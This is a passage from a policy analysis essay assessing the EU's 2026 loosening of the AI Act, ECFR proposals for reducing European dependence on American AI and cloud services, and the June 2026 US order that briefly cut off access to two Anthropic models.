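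His account of the AI proposal is also only partly right. He writes that it would slow down obligations for both high-risk and general-purpose systems. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament research briefing, lists the main changes, and they include a delay for high-risk systems but none for the duties of general-purpose model providers, which had applied to new models since August 2025. The nearest thing is a six-month grace period for generative AI systems already on the market to start marking their output as artificial. The proposal also contained several changes that Torreblanca does not mention:

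- Companies would no longer have to make sure their staff understood AI. Governments and the Commission would promote such training instead.
- A provider that judged its own system not to be high-risk, because it performed only a narrow or procedural task, would no longer have to register it in the EU database.
- Companies could, with safeguards, use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias in more kinds of AI system.
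- The Commission's AI Office would supervise AI built into the largest platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

The second change supports his worry that companies would gain too much discretion. The EU's data protection authorities, consumer groups and civil-society groups opposed it because it would make a company's judgement harder for outsiders to check. But the last change goes against his argument, because it moves supervision of many of the largest American companies from national authorities to Brussels, which is roughly the remedy for the problem he describes in Ireland.

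The final step in the argument is that concessions invite further demands. Torreblanca cites the 2025 trade deal between the EU and the United States, reached at Turnberry in Scotland, after which Gehrke had criticised the EU for refusing to use its anti-coercion instruments. Lutnick's response shows that the omnibus brought no relief from tariffs, but not that it caused the new demand. Trump had threatened tariffs over digital rules three months before the Commission published the omnibus, and CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* observes that the package left both laws Lutnick attacked unchanged.

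The United States pressed the EU both when it softened rules and when it enforced them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, and later that month the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. Torreblanca has good grounds for saying that simplification will not satisfy the Trump administration, but much weaker grounds for saying that it makes the administration more demanding.

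### Why the Commission changed course

His argument also depends on the omnibus being a concession to Washington. In *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, MacCarthy and Propp consider it mainly a reaction to European fears that digital rules were holding back European companies. They describe the changes to the GDPR and the AI Act as modest but the change of direction as dramatic.

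The order of events favours their reading. Draghi published his report two months before Trump's election. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in Budapest on 8 November 2024, days after the vote, but preparations had begun earlier. According to *Deregulatory avant-garde?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, a group of small EU countries with open economies had been asking for voluntary AI rules and fewer burdens on business since 2020. Stikker (2025) recalls in *By regulating AI we can prevent harm* that 44 chief executives asked the Commission in July 2025 to delay the AI Act by two years.

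The loosening also had a practical reason. According to the preamble to the final law, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities made the burden heavier than expected. The preamble alone is weak evidence, because legislators were unlikely to write into a law that they had yielded to a foreign government. But Niestadt reports the same delays from the Commission's consultations, and they would have caused problems under any American president.

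The contents of the package are perhaps the best evidence that American pressure was not the main cause. If it had been, the Commission would probably have offered changes to the DMA and DSA, which Washington cared about most. The Commission left both laws alone, and it opened three DMA investigations into cloud services the day before publishing the omnibus.

American pressure may still have had a small effect. Clingendael, a Dutch think tank, sees growing pressure on the EU to dilute its safeguards on AI and data, and a threat of tariffs can strengthen European politicians who already want lighter rules. But the evidence that the AI Act was loosened because of causes within Europe is considerably better. This weakens Torreblanca's charge of appeasement, but not his objections to the policy itself.

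### What the final law changed

The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026, and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The table shows how the main dates changed from the 2024 Act to the Commission's proposal and then the final law.

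| Obligation | AI Act, 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Final law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or other compliance tools were ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after such tools were ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
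| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | None | December 2026 |

Legislators turned the Commission's latest possible dates into fixed ones. Companies can plan around them, but the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

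The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies, had asked for these two dates. It had also sought a further six months for marking AI-generated content, but legislators instead shortened the grace period the Commission had proposed. The law is therefore looser than the 2024 Act but in some places stricter than the Commission's proposal. datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026) likewise found that, apart from the delays, the law offered less relief than expected.

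According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission can instead add AI requirements under the separate machinery law. It can also limit the Act where laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts already contain similar requirements. The AI Office gained its new supervisory role, but national authorities keep responsibility in areas including law enforcement, border control and finance.

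The economic gain looks small. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, just over half of it from dropping the duty to train staff. The delay to the high-risk rules accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. Even the full amount is less than 0.2% of the €300 billion in European savings that goes to the United States each year. The estimate leaves out other possible gains, such as companies launching products earlier or building products they otherwise would not have built. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which might have estimated these effects.

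*The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, concludes that the package falls far short of transformative reform. Bruegel thought the AI proposal could even slow the use of AI, because companies would have to wait for the revised law and then for more guidance, in addition to about two dozen sets of rules and guidelines the Act already required. It expected the law alone to take at least a year. Legislators needed just over seven months, but companies are still waiting for guidance and standards.

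Bruegel wants the EU to give up excessive precaution and let companies experiment more freely, arguing that bad AI models fail in the market long before regulators can act against them. This is plausible for a chatbot that annoys its users, but much less so for hiring software, where the employer is the customer and a wrongly rejected applicant may never learn that a machine was involved.

Vera Lúcia Raposo reached a similar verdict on the final law in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She supports the new ban, but thinks the Act's main problems are in its design. The standards have to suit fields as different as healthcare and policing, and few organisations are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard did not exist may still be waiting for that standard in December 2027.

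Raposo believes the Act demands too much and Torreblanca thinks the EU is conceding too much, but both are concerned about which companies benefit. Raposo argues that uncertainty favours companies with the lawyers, money and time to deal with it, while Torreblanca argues that loose obligations serve big technology firms more than small European ones. Small businesses raised similar concerns in the Commission's consultation, asking for guidance, support and simpler compliance more than for changes to the law. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called the proposal a step forward but warned that simplification alone would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

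## 2025 to 2026: reducing Europe's dependence on American AI

While the EU debated how far to loosen the AI Act, ECFR also published plans for Europe to supply more of its own technology. In June 2026 the American government ordered a leading AI company to cut off its foreign users, which partly tested whether the danger these plans were meant to address was real.

### Upgrading the AI Continent Action Plan

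The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aimed to expand Europe's AI infrastructure, data and skills. It included AI factories, which give European developers access to supercomputers, and much larger "gigafactories". ECFR's *Back to the future*, a policy alert from the same month, welcomed the plan but said it did too little about shortages of computing power and energy.

The alert recommended reserving a substantial part of the new capacity for open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. It cited an estimate that businesses would spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. That figure covers software in general, so it is weak evidence about AI models. The alert also called for special zones where data centres would get permits faster, in regions with high potential for renewable energy. Dublin, by contrast, had halted new data centres until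 2028.

Its boldest proposal was that the EU keep restricting exports of lithography equipment to China in return for an American guarantee of Europe's supply of AI chips. This equipment prints circuits onto chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the world's leading maker. At the time, most member states faced American limits on chip imports under a rule issued in Joe Biden's last weeks in office, which the Trump administration later dropped.

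This bargain offers Washington something it largely has already, since ASML has stopped some exports to China under American pressure. It would work only if Europe could credibly threaten to resume those exports. The United States might also be able to block them itself, because its export controls can apply to foreign companies whose products contain American technology.

### *Get over your X*

Verdi's policy brief *Get over your X*, which ECFR published in late 2025, opens with an imagined crisis. In the scenario, Trump issues an order in November 2026 that lets the president shut off American cloud services, AI applications and military software to foreign users. The order cites European digital rules and taxes as a threat to American security. In early 2027 Washington begins requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips and offers the EU an exemption if it drops its "unfair" rules.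 Chip orders for the gigafactories stall.

Verdi supports the scenario with real cases. During talks over minerals, American officials threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network, and the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after US sanctions. Microsoft has promised to challenge in court any order to shut down its European cloud services, but Verdi doubts that companies could hold out against a determined government. He also doesn't expect a new president to remove the risk, since Biden's chip limits, which were meant to keep chips from leaking to China, also restricted European allies.

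He proposes a limited version of the EuroStack. He agrees with its critics that owning every layer would be far too expensive, and wants "just enough" European capability to keep essential services running if a supplier cuts Europe off. European products should compete with American ones instead of replacing them. Public administration and defence should adopt them first, while tourism or farming can keep using American technology at less risk. The EU should begin where it is most exposed, in space, chips, cloud computing and AI. Telecoms equipment can wait, because Europe has Nokia and Ericsson.

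The brief gives each proposal a time frame. These are the main ones for cloud computing and AI:

| Time frame | Cloud computing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 years | Apply the Digital Markets Act to the dominant providers; ban fees for moving data to a competitor; require European providers for sensitive uses | Adopt the "28th regime" of common company rules; attract pension and insurance money; give open-source developers priority in gigafactories |
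| 2–5 years | Set quotas for public bodies to buy European | Reach 5% of world AI compute; lead in open-source models |
| 5–10 years | – | Reach 10% of world AI compute |

The cloud proposals respond to a fall in European companies' share of their home cloud market, from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70%. Government contracts could give European providers a customer base, since public procurement in the EU is worth around €2.5 trillion a year.

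Verdi's proposal on chips is more modest than the April alert's, which called for subsidies to make AI chips in Europe. He would start with the mainstream chips that carmakers and other manufacturers need. This would reduce dependence on China, but Europe would still buy its AI chips from Nvidia. "Just enough" would therefore not protect the gigafactories from the licensing squeeze in his scenario.

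### How fast would European compute have to grow?

Verdi expects the EU's planned gigafactories and France's data-centre projects to hold 2% of world AI compute by 2027. Raising that share to 5% means multiplying it by 2.5. European capacity must therefore grow by 2.5 times the factor by which world capacity grows:

EU growth factor = 2.5 × world growth factor

The 2–5 year period in the brief ends in 2030, three years after the 2027 starting point. The faster world compute grows in those three years, the more capacity the EU would need. It would need 2.5 times its 2027 capacity if world compute did not grow, about 8.4 times if world compute grew by 50% a year, and 20 times if world compute doubled every year. These growth rates are illustrative.

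The Commission itself aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity over five to seven years, according to Fortune's *European Union launches new tech sovereignty package* (2026). Tripling would raise Europe's share from 2% to 5% only if world capacity grew by no more than 20% in that time, or less than 4% a year. Such slow growth is hardly plausible when Meta alone plans to invest $125 billion in 2026. If the world also tripled its capacity, Europe's share would stay at 2%. Better chips would not help much, since they increase the computing power of data centres everywhere.

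The starting point is uncertain too. In WIRED Greece's *Άλεξ Πετρόπουλος* (2026), the AI policy researcher Alex Petropoulos puts Europe's share at 5% already, against 80% for America. If so, Verdi's medium-term target would only require Europe to maintain its share, but tripling capacity would achieve that only if world capacity grew by less than roughly 17% to 25% a year. But AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that the EU has scaled down its gigafactory plans, so 2% may prove optimistic.

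Verdi says 5% would be enough for European organisations to run some models locally and securely, but he does not explain why. Whether it is enough depends on how many chips those organisations need, which a share of the world total does not measure.

### Updating the AI Act and the action plan

Data centres also need European companies to use them. In a 2026 policy paper for ELIAMEP, a Greek foreign policy institute, Verdi reports an industry concern that no more than 70 companies or consortia could use the gigafactories. He argues that the EU must update its approach to AI, including the AI Act and the action plan, to address the reasons so few European AI companies grow large.

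He blames scarce venture capital and the divided single market more than regulation, as he and Torreblanca did in *Control-Alt-Deliver*. The International Monetary Fund compares the single market's internal barriers to a 110% tariff on services. The EU has 5% of the world's venture capital market, compared with 52% for the United States. Moving 0.1% of European insurers' assets into venture capital would provide another €10 billion.

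But Verdi accepts that the AI Act could deter new companies if the EU implements it badly. He cites estimates that meeting the high-risk requirements costs €193,000 to €330,000, a large sum for a start-up. He therefore supports simpler reporting for small companies but opposes removing safeguards, because he thinks that would reduce trust in AI and slow its adoption.

His own figures give this last argument little support. About 18% of small and medium-sized companies in the EU use AI, compared with estimates of 20% to 40% in the United States. Regulation is looser there, and far more people are concerned about AI than excited about it. Many things affect adoption, so the comparison does not show that safeguards discourage it, but public worry has evidently not kept American companies from using AI.

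### The Commission's tech sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a package with much the same aims as *Get over your X*. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), it contains two draft laws (the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act) and strategies for open-source software and for digital technology in energy. Verdi had asked for both laws, but the Commission was already planning the cloud and AI law and member states had called for the chips law, so the overlap does not show that ECFR influenced the package.

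The two are closest on cloud computing. The package includes plans to exclude cloud companies that fail new EU sovereignty criteria from sensitive work, according to *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026). William Echikson writes for CEPA that a strong majority of European countries had rejected similar French-led proposals a few years earlier.

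In other areas, the Commission was more cautious than Verdi or had different priorities. Critics complained that the package lacked explicit "Buy European" clauses, which Verdi had wanted for public purchasing. The package sets a target of €2 billion over seven years for open source, while Verdi had asked for a major share of the €50 billion InvestAI scheme. The Commission was more ambitious than Verdi on chips, as it also wants public money for a cutting-edge factory. Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026) adds that chip projects would get permits within 12 months. Space, one of Verdi's four priorities, is not among the package's main areas.

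Most of the large sums, including €200 billion for data centres by 2036, are amounts the Commission hopes to attract, not money it has. The two laws also need approval from the Parliament, which Echikson expects to toughen them, and the Council, which he thinks might weaken them.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Nine days after the Commission presented its package, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

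Fable 5 returned 19 days later, on 1 July, with stronger safeguards. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never released to the public, returned only for approved US government bodies and members of Anthropic's programme for securing critical software.

Part of this closely resembles Verdi's scenario. A government order, issued without warning on national security grounds, ended access within hours. Anthropic disputed the reasons but obeyed, much as Verdi had said American companies would have to. Earlier that month, the EU had agreed with Anthropic that the EU's cybersecurity agency would get access to Mythos 5, and the order overrode agreements of this kind too. The Next Web (2026) reports that Brussels then had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could no longer decide.

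The government appears to have acted for a different reason: someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It made no known demand about European rules. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials probably used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available, and that Europe was not the target. The government had also recently clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so a political motive is possible, but it would more likely concern the company than the EU.

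The effects were also much milder than in the scenario. Americans lost access as well, the interruption was short, and it affected two models rather than the cloud services that governments and companies use for their daily work. AI Frontiers judged the short-term damage to Europe limited because competing models could do most of the same tasks.

The episode is therefore strong evidence that Washington can withdraw AI from Europe almost at once, though it does little to show that Washington will do so to change European law. It resembles Biden's chip limits more than the imagined crisis, because Europeans lost out each time from a US decision that was mainly about something else. It still supports Verdi's case for alternatives, since a cut-off stops a service whether it is accidental or deliberate. ECFR does not appear to have published a response to the order.

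### Cost, quality and other ways to secure access

Echikson cites estimates of €3 trillion to €5 trillion for replacing non-European technology, with no guarantee of success. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) cites $300 billion and a decade of investment for a sovereign European stack. These estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, so they are very unlikely to describe the same project. Verdi's plan would be smaller than full replacement, but he gives no total cost for it, so readers cannot tell whether "just enough" is affordable.

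Quality may be a harder problem than cost. Grimm and a co-author argue in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* (June 2026) that small differences between models can bring large rewards in competitive work such as law or finance. A company that has to use a slightly worse European model could therefore lose much more than the difference in quality suggests. Catching up is also difficult, even for the richest companies. Meta is spending more on AI than Germany spends on defence but still trails the leaders.

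This objection is strongest against a general preference for European AI. It matters less for Verdi's plan, which leaves most companies free to buy American AI. For a tax office or an army, a reliable service may be worth more than the best one. But Grimm's essay warns that weaker models can also introduce security flaws, which would matter most in these sensitive uses.

Grimm proposes that Europe protect its access to American models by using them heavily, so that American companies would lose important customers if they were cut off. The risk of losing customers did not prevent the June order, under which Anthropic lost its customers for both models everywhere, but it may have helped to shorten the order.

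Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, three professors in Brussels, would rather negotiate. They want guaranteed access, models running on servers in Europe, joint safety tests and emergency procedures that do not suddenly exclude allies. In return, Europe could offer the expertise of ASML and the Belgian chip research centre Imec. Since a company's promise cannot override an order from its government, any guarantee would have to come from the US government, and a later administration could withdraw it.

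In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra, a leading advocate of the EuroStack, criticises the idea that Europe should give almost anything, including cheap energy and easier permits for American cloud companies, for access to the best American models.

Ward-Jackson and McBride propose a reserve capacity they call "AI latency", by analogy with countries that could build nuclear weapons quickly but have not done so. Europe would use American models in normal times while keeping the people, data and chips needed to produce a "good enough" replacement in a crisis. Governments would practise switching between suppliers and agree in advance what counts as an emergency.

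Keeping open models in reserve is probably the best answer to an interruption like the one in June. Nineteen days is too short to train a large new model, but long enough to switch to an open one that already runs on European computers. No foreign government can remotely delete a model that Europeans have downloaded. Verdi's emphasis on open-source AI fits well with this approach. A reserve is less convincing for cloud computing, because moving a government's data and software to another provider takes far longer than changing models. His case for using European providers from the start is therefore stronger there.

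### Enforcing rules against indispensable suppliers

Dependence also limits how far the EU can enforce the AI Act. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model and, in serious cases, require it to withdraw the model from the European market. But if European companies and public services relied on that model, withdrawal would hurt them much as the American order might have. The provider and its government would know this. A usable alternative would make the threat of withdrawal more credible, even if most customers never switched to it.

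Europe can still enforce its rules despite its dependence on American AI, as the Commission showed when it fined X in December 2025. American companies also need European customers. But in Verdi's scenario Washington uses chips as leverage to demand weaker rules, and it has already used tariffs for the same purpose.

Enforcement can in turn make it harder to build capacity. According to Grimm's essay, American companies hesitate to put their largest data centres in Europe partly because they fear fines, new taxes and changes to copyright rules. This reluctance could slow progress towards Verdi's 5% target, which does not require Europeans to own all the compute in the EU. The EU could reduce the reluctance by making its rules stable and predictable, without necessarily weakening them.

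Verdi also expects Washington to object to European preferences in public purchasing. He suggests not mentioning American dependence or the EuroStack, and offering concessions elsewhere, as the EU did when it built its Galileo satellite navigation system. The Commission instead put "sovereignty" in the name of its package, and American technology groups promptly called it protectionist. Verdi's proposed concessions concern cutting-edge chips and AI infrastructure, not digital rules. This is consistent with Torreblanca's warning in *Thrown under the omnibus* that giving way on rules invites further demands. But European alternatives will take years to build, and until then the EU will have to enforce the AI Act against companies whose models and chips it still needs.
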